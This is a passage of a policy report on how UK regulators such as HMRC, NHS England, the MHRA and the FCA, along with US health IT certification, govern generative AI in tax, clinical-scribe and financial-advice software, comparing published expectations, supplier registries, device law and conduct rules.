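# How sector regulators govern generative AI in third-party software: published expectations, accreditation lists, medical device approval and financial conduct rules

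## Software between people and regulators, and the four ways of governing it

Intermediary software is commercial software that sits between a person or firm and a regulated system or service. For example, a taxpayer enters figures in a tax filing program, which sends the return to the tax authority. Another example is the AI scribe, which records a clinical conversation and drafts a transcript, summary or letter. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls this ambient voice technology. Banks and financial advisers use similar tools to summarise client meetings and prepare correspondence. Many of these products now contain generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or other content from an input.

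HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, receives most of its returns through third-party software. In its plan for stronger software standards, HMRC (2026) put the share at about 90% in 2024–25. HMRC's *Strategic approach to third party software* (2026), published the same day, gives the figure as almost 90% of digital returns, and reports that the number of companies involved rose from around 600 to almost 3,000 over a decade. Neither document gives separate figures for products that contain generative AI. A 2026 Starling Bank survey, cited in Flanagan's *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*, provides some evidence of demand. One in five sole traders in the survey used AI for tax and accounting support, though that may include general-purpose chatbots as well as tax products.

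NHS England, which leads the health service in England, has directed NHS organisations to deploy AI scribes quickly, and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers by 8 October 2026. In finance, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes advisers using AI to summarise fact-finds, the records of a client's circumstances, or to draft suitability letters, which explain why a recommendation fits the client. The review places these uses at the least autonomous end of what firms may do with AI.

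Regulators care about the software because a single error in it can affect many people. A product that applies a tax rule wrongly can get every return it prepares wrong, whereas a person who misreads the rule gets one return wrong. Each taxpayer remains responsible for their own return, even when the software made the error.

### From the model supplier to the user

Four parties usually make up the chain from model to user. A foundation model supplier trains a general-purpose model. The developer builds a product around that model, adding instructions, reference material, templates and connections to other systems, and sells it. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or an advice firm, buys the product, connects it to its own records and trains its staff. The end user supplies the input and approves the result. There is often also a patient or client who bears the consequences without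 using the software. A sole trader who files alone has a shorter chain, with no deploying organisation to vet the product first.

An error can enter at any of these points. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false text. HMRC asks developers to make users aware of this in its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you're a software developer*. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, treats hallucination as a known hazard that manufacturers should reduce by design before they resort to warnings. The underlying model can also change. Mills notes that AI models update continuously rather than on fixed release cycles, so a developer's tests may have covered a version that customers no longer use.

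The developer adds risks of its own. A tax product that relies on last year's legislation will give outdated answers even if the model is good, so HMRC expects developers to test their products, control versions and update source data as the law changes. The organisation deploying the software can also introduce mistakes by integrating it poorly. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns about staff copying and pasting text between a scribing product and the patient record. It also covers accents and speech impairments that reduce accuracy, and badly placed microphones.

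Users may also give the product wrong information or use it beyond its purpose, for example by typing an instruction that leads a scribe to suggest a diagnosis. They are the last people able to stop an error before it reaches the record. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, among the risks a deploying organisation has to manage.

People and organisations that rely on third-party software can be responsible for its errors. In tax, responsibility stays with the taxpayer, while HMRC holds software providers to its published standards. In the English NHS, suppliers must verify the clinical safety of their products under the DCB0129 standard, and deploying organisations complete their own safety case and hazard log under a companion standard, DCB0160. NHS England warns that if nobody can establish which party is liable for an injury, liability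 may default to the hospital trust or primary care provider. According to Mills, financial firms remain responsible for outcomes even where their systems rely on external models.

None of these arrangements puts the main duty on the foundation model supplier, though finance has a partial exception. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, and financial regulators then oversee the services it supplies to the sector. That power deals with outages and shared dependence on one supplier, and is poorly suited to individual errors such as a wrong sentence in one client's letter.

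### Four approaches compared

Regulators have tried to govern this chain in four ways. The first is to publish expectations for developers without penalties, as HMRC did for generative AI in January 2026. The second is to keep a public registry of suppliers that have submitted evidence, as NHS England does for AI scribes. The third is medical device law, which requires checks before sale for software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, with stricter checks for higher risks. The fourth is financial conduct rules, which hold the firm that uses the software responsible for how its customers fare, rather than regulating the software itself. The main UK example is the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023.

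| | Published expectations | Supplier registry | Medical device approval | Financial conduct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK example** | HMRC's generative AI guidelines | NHS England's AI scribe registry | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | FCA's Consumer Duty |
| **Who is bound** | Nobody; the guidelines address developers | Developers that choose to apply | Developers whose product has a medical purpose | Financial firms that serve retail customers |
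| **When the check happens** | No scheduled check | On application, with later reviews possible | Before sale, then surveillance in use | Throughout the life of the product or service |
| **Evidence** | None to submit | NHS assessment form, demonstration videos, evidence of benefit, performance document, signed declaration | Clinical evidence, risk management, quality systems, labelling and instructions | Monitoring of customer outcomes; annual report to the firm's board |
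| **Who examines it** | Nobody outside the developer | An NHS procurement hub, for completeness; local NHS buyers, for their own assurance | The developer itself for low-risk devices; an independent approved body for the rest | The firm's board; the FCA through supervision |
| **What happens on breach** | No penalty under the guidelines; HMRC can withdraw system access for breach of separate terms | No listing, though the developer may resubmit | No lawful sale without the required steps; corrective action for devices already in use | Redress to customers where appropriate; FCA supervisory or enforcement action |

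The entries in the row on examination involve very different amounts of effort. The hub checks each registry submission for completeness and gives feedback on the videos, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026). NHS England does not endorse the suppliers it lists, and leaves assurance to the local organisation that buys the software. For medical devices, an approved body reviews the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality systems. However, *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a government background paper, explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own conformity. Self-certification therefore exists in a binding regime as well as in voluntary ones.

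Conduct rules differ from the other three approaches in where the evidence comes from. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) describes checking whether customers get good outcomes in practice as a key part of the Consumer Duty. A firm can do some of this checking before launch, but much of the evidence will exist only after customers have used the service.

### Binding force and level of detail

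Discussions of these approaches often confuse whether a requirement is binding with how detailed it is. A requirement may state a principle and leave the method open, or it may set out in detail what to do. The FCA's rulebook shows that principles can be binding and that detailed provisions need not be.

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* marks each provision as a rule (R) or guidance (G). "A firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers" is a rule. It sets no accuracy threshold or test method, and it applies equally to a letter drafted by a language model and one typed by an adviser. The guidance is more detailed, with examples of how a firm might redesign a product or update its advice, but it has less legal force than the rule it explains.

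The NHS registry, by contrast, is voluntary but has detailed application requirements. In February 2026, applicants had to submit ten items, including a separate demonstration video for each capability, in MP4 format and no longer than three minutes. DCB0129 applies to digital products in the NHS whether or not the supplier joins the registry. A developer that wants NHS customers may still feel it has little choice commercially but to apply, since NHS England points buyers to the registry.

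HMRC's generative AI expectations are broad and non-binding. HMRC expects developers to be transparent, build in human oversight and act ethically, but leaves them to work out how. Medical device law is binding and much more specific. Under its classification rules, for instance, software intended to allow direct diagnosis generally needs a certificate from an approved body.

These labels apply to individual documents, because a single regulator usually issues several kinds. HMRC publishes expectations and also sets terms of use for its Developer Hub, through which many products connect to its systems. It can deny, suspend or remove access when a developer breaks those terms. The MHRA's guidance on AI scribes is non-binding but describes binding law. The FCA also publishes examples of good practice, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement in relation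 to products* (2026) reports that the July 2026 set was not intended to create new requirements. The FCA calls its approach principles-based and plans no extra regulations for AI, but existing rules still apply to firms that use it.

### One drafting tool in three settings

A software product can use a language model to draft an entry or letter from a conversation and a set of records, for a person to approve. In a tax product, the model uses a sole trader's chat and bank transactions to draft an expense for their return. In a clinic, it uses a consultation and the patient's record to draft a letter. In an advice firm, it uses a client meeting and the client's file to draft a suitability letter.

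The technology could be identical in all three, and data protection law applies throughout. The sector rules differ:

- In the tax product, the developer meets HMRC's non-binding expectations on generative AI and, if the product connects through the Developer Hub, the binding terms of use.
- In the clinic, the tool falls outside medical device law if its maker intends it only to present existing information for a clinician to review, which leaves the NHS clinical safety standards and the voluntary registry.
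- In the advice firm, the firm answers to the FCA under the Consumer Duty, and its senior managers are personally accountable under a separate regime, whoever built the model.

The clinical case closely follows one of the MHRA's examples. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) disputes it, arguing that these tools do more than transcribe because they use generative AI to identify, interpret and prioritise information.

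The model might mistake a hypothetical remark for a fact. In NHS England's clinical example, a patient's hypothetical statement becomes a confirmed diagnosis. The sole trader might say she would claim for a van if she bought one, then find the van among her expenses. The advice client might say he would take more risk if he had no mortgage, and the letter might record a high tolerance for risk.

If nobody notices the mistake, the sole trader has filed an inaccurate return for which she is responsible. The clinician should have caught the mistake on review, and the trust may be liable. The advice firm may owe its client redress if the harm was foreseeable. Only the developer, perhaps with the model supplier's help, can correct the fault for every customer at once, and its reasons to do so vary with the setting. A tax developer needs to protect its access to HMRC's systems. In the clinical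 and advice settings, much depends on what the buyer negotiated. In its letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England therefore asks boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

### Measuring behaviour and measuring safety

Judging whether one of these approaches works involves at least two questions, and the evidence for them comes from different sources. An approach changes developer behaviour if developers do something observable that they would not otherwise have done, such as publishing documentation, running a test before release, adding a step that makes the user review the draft, or withdrawing a feature. Researchers can count such actions fairly easily, but it is harder to establish what developers would have done anyway.

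A safety outcome concerns the entries themselves and the people they affect. The most direct measure is an error rate, such as the number of false or missing facts per hundred drafts. It matters whether errors are counted before or after human review, because drafts of different quality can produce the same final record, depending on how careful the reviewer is. An error may then lead to harm, such as a delayed treatment, a tax penalty or an unsuitable investment. Many errors cause no harm, but a rare one may be serious.

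The registry listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, up from 19 in an earlier report by HTN, a health technology news site. The increase shows a change in behaviour, as more developers have assembled and submitted evidence, but it does not measure outcomes such as how often their products make mistakes. HTN also reported that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body had begun to investigate whether scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm.

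Recalls and incident reports are hard to interpret because they depend on both how often products fail and how hard anyone looks for failures. In June 2025 the MHRA introduced new surveillance and reporting requirements for device manufacturers in Great Britain. A rise in reported incidents since then could mean that devices had become less safe, or that manufacturers had become better at finding and reporting problems. Error rates are also a weak measure of what regulation achieved, since they may fall when a supplier releases a better foundation model.

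## Publishing expectations and leaving the design to developers

HMRC published its few pages of expectations for generative AI in tax software on 28 January 2026. Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. HMRC had promised a set of AI principles only the year before, in its 2025 Transformation Roadmap, a plan for modernising the tax system. It does not expect to finish its stronger general standards for tax software until mid to late 2027. According to *HMRC’s plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025), the roadmap aimed to give developers the confidence to add AI features while limiting the risk of error and non-compliance. Without published principles, developers would have to guess what HMRC might object to.

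Under published expectations, developers also pay no assessor and can release updates without waiting for approval. This matters most to small companies, for which the fixed cost of certification would be large relative to sales. HMRC's expectations do not specify a model or type of interface, so the same expectation of accuracy covers a chatbot that answers questions about allowances and a tool that sorts bank transactions. It would still apply if the developer replaced the model.

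HMRC leaves design to developers mainly because they know their products and users better. In its strategic approach, HMRC explains that tax is often one function of a larger product, such as an accounting package, and that it does not want to direct how companies build the rest. Developers can also see where users hesitate or misunderstand a question, while HMRC mostly sees the finished return.

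The argument is weaker for features that bring the developer no commercial benefit. HMRC partly accepts this and is exploring ways to pay developers for features useful only to HMRC. It also acknowledges that a small number of providers sell products that fall below expected standards. Publishing expectations works only if developers act on them without enforcement, and whether they do is an empirical question.

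### HMRC's five expectations

The guidance has five headings. Under each, an outsider could check some of the expectations, but others describe qualities for which HMRC gives no measure.

| Expectation | What an outside tester could check | What has no clear test |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Whether the product discloses its use of generative AI, identifies its sources and lets users report problems | Whether users understand how the model processes the source data |
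| **Reliable source data** | Whether reference material is official and current; whether results are right in cases with known answers | How accurate the product has to be |
| **Human oversight** | Whether users can correct entries; whether the product flags complex cases | Which stages are "appropriate" for oversight |
| **Security and privacy** | Encryption, penetration tests, compliance with data protection law | How far "strong" security goes beyond legal requirements |
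| **Ethics** | Whether the developer audits for bias; whether results differ between groups of users | Whether the system is "demonstrably serving the public good" |

A tester can check most of the transparency expectations by opening the product and seeing whether it tells users about the AI and identifies its sources. HMRC also expects users to understand how the software processes those sources, which is harder to achieve. A developer can show which passage of guidance the product retrieved, but usually cannot explain exactly how a language model turned it into an answer.

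HMRC expects products to draw on material such as legislation, case law and HMRC's own publications, and to produce results that comply with the law. It also expects developers to monitor their products continuously. A tester could prepare a set of sole traders' records with known answers, include a hypothetical remark about buying a van, and count the entries the product gets wrong. HMRC provides no such test records or pass mark, so two developers with very different error rates could both say they had followed the guidance.

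It is also unclear whether "source data" includes the foundation model's training data. A developer chooses the documents that its product looks up, but it did not choose the much larger body of text used to train the model and usually cannot inspect it. HMRC's expectation that training data be diverse and representative raises the same problem. Even so, HMRC makes developers responsible for ensuring that any model they use has strong controls.

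HMRC gives developers less freedom over the final calculation. Third-party software for Self Assessment, the system for personal tax returns, must use HMRC's own tax calculator, according to *Setting standards for tax software* (Dodwell, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a discussion paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies. A language model is therefore more likely to cause errors in the figures that go into the calculation than in the calculation itself. It might, for example, treat a private purchase as a business expense.

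On human oversight, HMRC expects software to support human judgement, prompt users to check results "where needed" and recommend professional advice in complex cases. A tester could give the product difficult cases and check whether it flags them. It is even easier to check that the product reminds users that they are responsible for the return, but a reminder may do little to help them find a mistake. Security is the most familiar of the five areas because testing methods exist and data protection law already binds developers.

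The hardest expectations to test are under the ethics heading. HMRC does not explain how a developer would demonstrate that its product serves the public good. A tool that finds every deduction a sole trader can lawfully claim serves its user well but reduces tax revenue, and the guidance does not help a developer weigh the two. HMRC also expects developers to ensure that all outputs fully comply with legal requirements. Read literally, this expectation would rule out even a single wrong answer, yet under transparency HMRC expects users to be aware that models make things up.

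HMRC does not endorse any developer or product, and tells developers not to imply that they act on its behalf. Taxpayers must declare that their return is correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. Dodwell and colleagues call software a "black box" to many users, because people without a tax background can check the figures they typed in but are much less able to review what the software does with them. They therefore recommend that HMRC explain when a taxpayer whose software made an error would still count as having taken reasonable care, which can determine whether the taxpayer faces a penalty.

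Professional advisers have somewhat more help than sole traders who file alone, who have no professional body to turn to. Seven professional bodies published guidance on using AI in tax work in the same month as HMRC's guidance. ICAEW's *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026) describes the two as broadly aligned, though ICAEW, an accountancy body, is one of the seven.

### Access to HMRC's systems

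HMRC has more power over developers because it controls the systems that most tax products connect to. Products connect through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data. Before a product can use the live APIs on the Developer Hub, its developer must answer the questions in HMRC's *Terms of use*, and HMRC staff review the answers. The questions cover advertising, accessibility, encryption, penetration testing and whether customers can take their data to another provider. Developers must report breaches of personal or customer data within 72 hours. For some services, they must also send HMRC data that helps it detect fraud.

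None of the questions is about generative AI or whether the tax figures are right, so a developer could answer all of them satisfactorily while ignoring much of the AI guidance.

HMRC states that the terms do not create a legal relationship with developers, and its sanction for a breach is the loss of access. By June 2026 it had added a warning to the terms that it may reject further access requests from developers who persistently fail to comply.

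Losing access would be serious for a company whose product exists to file returns. It would also hurt the company's customers, especially close to a filing deadline, which makes the sanction difficult to use. Dodwell and colleagues knew of no case in which HMRC had used it. They also found that HMRC did not constantly monitor products for compliance but relied on complaints from users, competitors and professional bodies. HMRC told them it was confident that it would learn of serious violations this way. Complaints may reveal misleading advertising or a security failure, which other people can see, but they are less likely to reveal a plausible but wrong expense, because a user who has not noticed the mistake has no reason to complain.

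The terms also left out the older services, which predate them, through which software sends Self Assessment and Corporation Tax returns in XML format. When Dodwell and colleagues wrote in July 2025, developers using only these services had no formal agreement with HMRC. HMRC could block their products only by denying access to users one at a time.

HMRC cannot use this sanction against products that do not connect to it, because they have no access to withdraw. These include general-purpose chatbots and specialist tools that work out part of a return, such as a claim for research and development relief. A sole trader can ask a chatbot whether a van is an allowable expense, then type the figure into HMRC's own website, which received just under half of online Self Assessment returns in 2025. HMRC's AI guidance is addressed to commercial products that help customers with their taxes, so it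 may well apply to some unconnected products.

Other products avoid the APIs by signing in to HMRC's website as the customer. If a product collects customers' sign-in details on its own page, HMRC treats this as a breach of its online services terms. In its external integration approach, HMRC (2026) also promised stronger controls to stop unconnected third parties from entering its systems without oversight.

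### The case for monitoring

In July 2025, Dodwell and colleagues recommended that HMRC set wider standards for all software used to file tax returns, monitor compliance and "not simply accept assurances from software providers". Bill Dodwell, the first author, knew HMRC well as one of its non-executive directors.

They were concerned partly about who would use the software. Making Tax Digital for Income Tax requires sole traders and landlords above an income threshold to keep digital records and report through software. HMRC expected about 780,000 people to join in April 2026 and around 2.7 million by April 2028. Many run very small businesses and have little ability to judge whether a product is reliable. The most common error Dodwell and colleagues found was counting a purchase twice, once from the bank data and once from the invoice. They suggested that software could prevent this by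 matching the two records, perhaps using AI to ask the user about similar amounts. They also suggested that HMRC should consider making such checks a standard.

The paper suggested that developers notify HMRC when they use AI to analyse data or decide on tax treatment, and that HMRC consider requiring disclosure of any supporting software that contributes to a return. Such disclosure would give HMRC some information about the specialist tools that never connect to its systems, although a taxpayer might not think to mention a chatbot.

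The paper proposed that HMRC register software companies, set standards and be clear about the consequences of a breach. It did not recommend regulating developers as tax advisers, because most of them do not give advice. Developers would still be free to design their own products. For example, HMRC could specify that a product must not count the same purchase twice, then test the product, without telling the developer how to match the records.

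### The plan for stronger standards

HMRC took up several of these ideas in its March 2026 plan. The plan has five themes:

- **Product integrity:** developers would show before release that their calculations are accurate, testing them against current law.
- **Supporting correct outcomes:** products would prompt or warn users as they enter data, especially where the rules are complex.
- **Data accountability:** products would keep transaction records and audit trails, and give HMRC access where required.
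- **Error management:** developers would detect errors that affect tax, report significant problems to HMRC and fix them promptly.
- **Misuse and fraud prevention:** developers would identify misuse and make large-scale abuse harder.

All of the themes could apply to generative AI, but none is specific to it. The AI guidance has no accuracy test, and the product integrity theme comes closest to providing one. HMRC lists the AI guidance among its current expectations, and says in its strategic approach that it will consider whether developers need anything more.

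The new standards would cover the older XML services as well as the newer APIs, which would close one of the gaps that Dodwell and colleagues identified. They would still not cover software that does not connect to HMRC.

HMRC planned to draft the standards with industry until autumn 2026 and test them with developers until early 2027. It would then evaluate them, align them with the terms of use and confirm a transition period by late 2027. The plan introduced no enforceable requirements, and HMRC was still exploring how to uphold the standards. HMRC can still suspend access and is also considering clearer expectations for senior leaders in software companies.

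HMRC had intended to move faster, with voluntary standards by April 2026. It dropped the plan after software companies raised concerns about the level of detail and the transition to mandatory standards, according to the February minutes of HMRC's *Strategic Software Forum* (2026), a regular meeting with the industry. Companies at the meeting asked HMRC to distinguish clearly between "should", "must" and "may", and to separate emerging ideas from good practice and binding standards. They also asked for a definition of software, since spreadsheets and AI-assisted functions are hard to classify. These requests complicate the claim that expectations take little effort to follow, because a developer may spend a good deal of time working out what a vague expectation requires, particularly if it might later become compulsory.

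The meeting also raised a practical problem with leaving testing to developers. The Business Application Software Developers Association, a trade body, complained that HMRC's test environment did not retain the data developers submitted, often used unrealistic values and behaved differently from the live system. HMRC agreed to look at improvements. A developer can test an AI feature on its own records, but needs a realistic copy of HMRC's systems to follow an error through to the submitted return.

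In April, HMRC told the forum that it would move on to designing the standards jointly with industry. Members suggested starting with a pilot in one tax, such as PAYE, through which employers deduct tax from wages. They also discussed whether HMRC should check products through traditional accreditation or automated methods. Only nine outside organisations attended, including large developers such as Sage and Xero. HMRC has consulted more widely in workshops, but smaller companies may find it harder to take part in detailed drafting. As of early December 2026, HMRC does not appear to have published a draft of the standards.

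The government has proposed a stronger power to inspect tax software. Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 lets HMRC inspect computers that hold relevant tax records. Under a draft clause published in July 2026, the power would cover anything through which relevant information can be found. HMRC (2026) says in its explanatory note that this includes "software applications and logic", and that the software's creator may have to give reasonable help. In *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, Ingham (2026) reports that the change should take effect in 2027 if Parliament passes the Finance Bill.

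This power would support HMRC's existing rights to obtain information. It would not let HMRC inspect any product it chose, and existing safeguards such as tribunal approval would still apply. It could help an officer find out how a product produced a doubtful figure, but it would not set a standard for developers to meet before release. Some developers have objected to other parts of the same package. Recap's *HMRC information powers cryptoasset service providers response* argues that compulsory notices would in practice bind only UK companies, so customers who value privacy might move to overseas competitors. Recap has a commercial interest in the outcome, but enforcement against foreign software suppliers is difficult.

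### More specific expectations for school software

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) product safety standards, updated in January 2026, are much more detailed than HMRC's guidance. They apply in England and are mainly for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. Like HMRC's expectations, they are guidance, although some overlap with binding law on data protection and online safety.

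The department expects products for learners to start with hints by default and show the full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. A product should avoid phrases such as "I think", which might suggest that the software is a person. It should have time limits that learners cannot bypass, with a record of the reason whenever a teacher overrides one. Before a school can activate the product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the staff member responsible for safeguarding, so that serious alerts reach them.

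A tester posing as a pupil could check many of these features quickly. Checking others requires judgement, for example about whether an attempt was genuine or the developer did "sufficient" testing. Companies further up the supply chain have to meet some of the standards, and the department makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that they do.

The standards also show that a regulator can revise detailed expectations quickly. In the first version, published in January 2025, the department allowed developers to add a separate filter on top of an AI product. A year later it expected filtering to be built in, so that a school would buy a complete system, and it added sections on cognitive and emotional development. It also renamed the document from "expectations" to "standards", though most provisions still begin with "we expect".

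Detailed standards also have disadvantages. Several provisions assume that the product is a chatbot and may need rewriting as interfaces change. A feature can also be easy to test but offer little protection. Anyone can check whether a product says "I think", but it is much harder to establish how far removing the phrase reduces a child's emotional dependence on the product. Developers may still need help interpreting the standards. The department is working with the University of Oxford on practical examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to illustrate the standards with imagined products and conversations.

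HMRC could be similarly specific without choosing a model or designing a product. For instance, it could expect software to ask for confirmation before entering a figure from a chat in a return, or publish sample records for developers to test their products against. Accuracy may even be easier to test in tax than in education, because many tax questions have a correct answer, whereas teachers can reasonably disagree about how much help a pupil should get.

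## Listing products whose makers have shown evidence

A developer can follow HMRC's AI expectations without showing anyone that it has done so. Under the second approach, a public body asks developers for evidence and publishes the names of those that supply it. The main argument for this is that buyers cannot each assess every product. A GP practice choosing an AI scribe would need to understand data protection law, clinical safety standards and language models, and other practices would have to repeat the work. Suppliers would answer the same questions hundreds of times. If they send their evidence to one place instead, every buyer can start from the same evidence.

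A list also gives developers a commercial reason to produce evidence, because customers may ask a developer why it is not listed. This can work without penalties, as long as buyers take notice of the list. It can also work for products that do not connect to any system the regulator controls, which HMRC's power over access does not cover.

Lists are also quick to set up. NHS England invited applications to its registry of AI scribe suppliers on 29 October 2025 and published the first version about eleven weeks later, on 16 January 2026. It had reason to hurry, because in June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, its national chief clinical information officer, had written to NHS bodies advising caution about unregulated scribes. The British Medical Association then advised GPs to pause their use unless they had carried out data protection and safety checks. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient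 voice technologies registry* (2025) reports that Price-Forbes called the registry a "tactical response" to the use of scribes in the NHS. Few practices could have assessed a scribe thoroughly on their own, so without a list many would probably have given up on the technology or used it unchecked.

### How a supplier joins the NHS registry

Suppliers download an application pack from an online procurement portal, answer questions and upload their evidence. The broadest of the ten items in NHS England's original notice is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's standard assessment for digital products, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability. Suppliers complete the assessment themselves and attach the supporting certificates and documents, including those on clinical safety.

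The original notice also required suppliers to prove that they had registered their product with the MHRA as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, and to provide evidence that they monitored its safety in use. Suppliers also provide indicative prices, a form on how the scribe connects to patient records, material explaining how it works and the demonstration videos, all of which help buyers compare products. An authorised officer of each supplier signs a declaration about the product's capabilities and performance.

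Most of this evidence is not specific to AI. The main exception is a document on performance and monitoring, in which the supplier describes the model's accuracy, limits and biases, and how it controls the model. Price-Forbes said the registry would go further than existing NHS standards by adding criteria for AI and large language models.

The supplier must also show that its product has already benefited the NHS, for example through case studies. This keeps out products untried in English hospitals or surgeries, but new companies need NHS users before they can join a list that would help them find NHS users. Case studies are also fairly weak evidence, since a supplier can choose the sites where its product did well.

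The National Commercial and Procurement Hub, which runs the process for NHS England, aims to review an application within two weeks. If the application is complete, the hub adds the supplier to the registry and the supplier's evidence to a resource library.

NHS buyers can ask the hub for this evidence, but the public page lists little more than the suppliers' names. Outside researchers and competing suppliers might be the first to spot an exaggerated claim, but they cannot check the documents through the registry.

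### The work left to local buyers

NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes only a check that applications are complete, which does not separate accurate scribes from inaccurate ones. Because the notice sets no accuracy threshold, one supplier could report that its scribe turns a patient's hypothetical remark into a diagnosis in one note out of 50, another could report one in 5,000, and both applications could be complete. A buyer would have to read both applications, notice the difference and work out whether the suppliers had measured errors in the same way.

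Suppliers also declare some of the evidence themselves. The notice refers to "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", but a manufacturer registers a product in this class by its own declaration, and an independent body may never have examined the product.

It has since become less clear who needs this registration. In July 2026, as the MHRA published guidance under which some scribes fall outside device law, NHS England removed Class I registration from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate. The opening paragraph of the revised notice still requires suppliers to hold it. The law firm Bird & Bird interprets the requirement as applying "where applicable", but adds that suppliers will generally need to register to be listed. A developer whose scribe is not a medical device cannot tell from the notice alone whether the developer is allowed to apply for listing.

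GP practices, hospital trusts and integrated care boards, which plan NHS services in each area, buy products under their own procedures. The registry saves them from having to collect documents, but they still need someone who can judge whether a hazard log is thorough or an accuracy figure is credible. A large trust may employ such a person, but a small practice probably does not.

The evidence can also go out of date. NHS England makes suppliers responsible for telling the hub about changes to their products and sets no schedule for further reviews, so a buyer could be reading about a model the supplier has since replaced.

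A further risk is that people mistake the list for an endorsement, despite NHS England's disclaimer. NHS England's own announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to take advantage of the registry and said it required suppliers to comply with standards. It also cited results from a study at nine sites, including a 23.5% increase in the time clinicians spent interacting directly with patients. The study tested only one scribe, made by Tortus, while the list had 19 suppliers.

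Suppliers have an interest in promoting their place on the list. T-Pro, for example, says its inclusion reflects decades of experience, although the hub checked only that its application was complete. A practice manager could easily mistake the list for a set of approved products.

The registry has grown to 30 suppliers. It had 23 by 28 April 2026, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026). The page that NHS England edited on 8 October adds twelve names to the original list in HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* and omits one, Optum (EMIS). It does not explain the omission. Optum may have withdrawn or changed its product, but a buyer would want to know if NHS England had removed it because of a problem.

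As the list grows, it also narrows a buyer's choice less. It now includes suppliers ranging from Microsoft to dental software specialists, and NHS England does not rank them. NHS England calls the registry a first phase and is working on a national plan for "assured, standardised services", which suggests it may eventually examine products more closely.

### HMRC's lists of recognised software

HMRC publishes lists of software it recognises as able to file particular kinds of return. In June 2025 the lists contained about 1,100 commercial products, according to Dodwell and colleagues. There were 453 packages for VAT and 27 for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax, with another 11 in development. The lists matter to sole traders joining the new system, who have to find compatible software.

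To gain recognition, a developer runs HMRC test scenarios through a test version of the relevant service and sends the resulting files to HMRC's developer support team for review. HMRC may ask for a demonstration, but it does not require a copy of the product or examine it in detail.

HMRC recognition is stricter than the NHS registry in one respect, because HMRC staff look at output from a set test, whereas the hub looks at material the supplier has prepared. However, HMRC's test covers much less. It can show that a product submits a return correctly, but it would not reveal that an AI feature had earlier wrongly put a van, for example, among a sole trader's expenses.

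HMRC can also use recognition to require particular functions. For example, software for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax must either show users HMRC's estimate of the tax due or direct them to HMRC's online services. HMRC could in principle set requirements for AI features in the same way.

HMRC also bars developers that have signed its terms of use from advertising a product as "accredited" or "approved", though they may call it "HMRC recognised". That term is accurate, but many taxpayers probably do not know how it differs from the other two.

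If a developer breaks the terms, HMRC first gives it a chance to fix the problem and can then withdraw recognition. Withdrawing recognition is milder than cutting off the product's access, since existing customers could presumably continue to file while the developer fixed the problem. Dodwell and colleagues knew of no case of HMRC withdrawing recognition either. They suggested, among other standards, that developers give HMRC a description of each product with its version number and notify it of major updates. This would make it easier to tell whether a recognised product had changed since HMRC saw it tested.

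### Certification of health record software in the United States

The United States has a more demanding scheme for electronic health records, the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the criteria. ONC authorises private bodies to test products against these criteria and issue the certificates. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) describes certification as an indication that the technology is secure and functional.

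The scheme is formally voluntary but, as Healthcare Dive notes, certification allows software to qualify for incentives in federal programmes, so a developer without it would struggle to sell to many hospitals. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians. This is good evidence that developers will submit to outside testing when enough of their customers need them to. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same for the NHS registry, which has no comparable payments attached.

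| | NHS England's registry | HMRC recognition | US certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer provides** | Documents, videos and a signed declaration | Files from HMRC's test scenarios | Software for testing against federal criteria |
| **Who examines it** | A procurement hub | HMRC's developer support team | Bodies authorised by ONC |
| **What they check** | Whether the application is complete | Whether test submissions work | Whether the product meets each criterion |
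| **Information about AI** | A document on performance and monitoring | None | Details of predictive tools, until 28 December 2026 |
| **What the developer gains** | A place on a list that NHS buyers consult | A place on HMRC's list | Eligibility for federal incentive programmes |

How the schemes rank for rigour depends on what a buyer wants to know. HMRC tests something the NHS hub does not, but a buyer worried about a language model would learn more from the NHS documents. Even in the American scheme, the main requirement for AI was that developers disclose information about it.

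### The American disclosure duty and its removal

ONC introduced that requirement in a rule called HTI-1. The requirement applied to predictive tools in certified software, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. These tools differ from an AI scribe that only drafts notes, but hospitals have the same difficulty judging a model that another company built.

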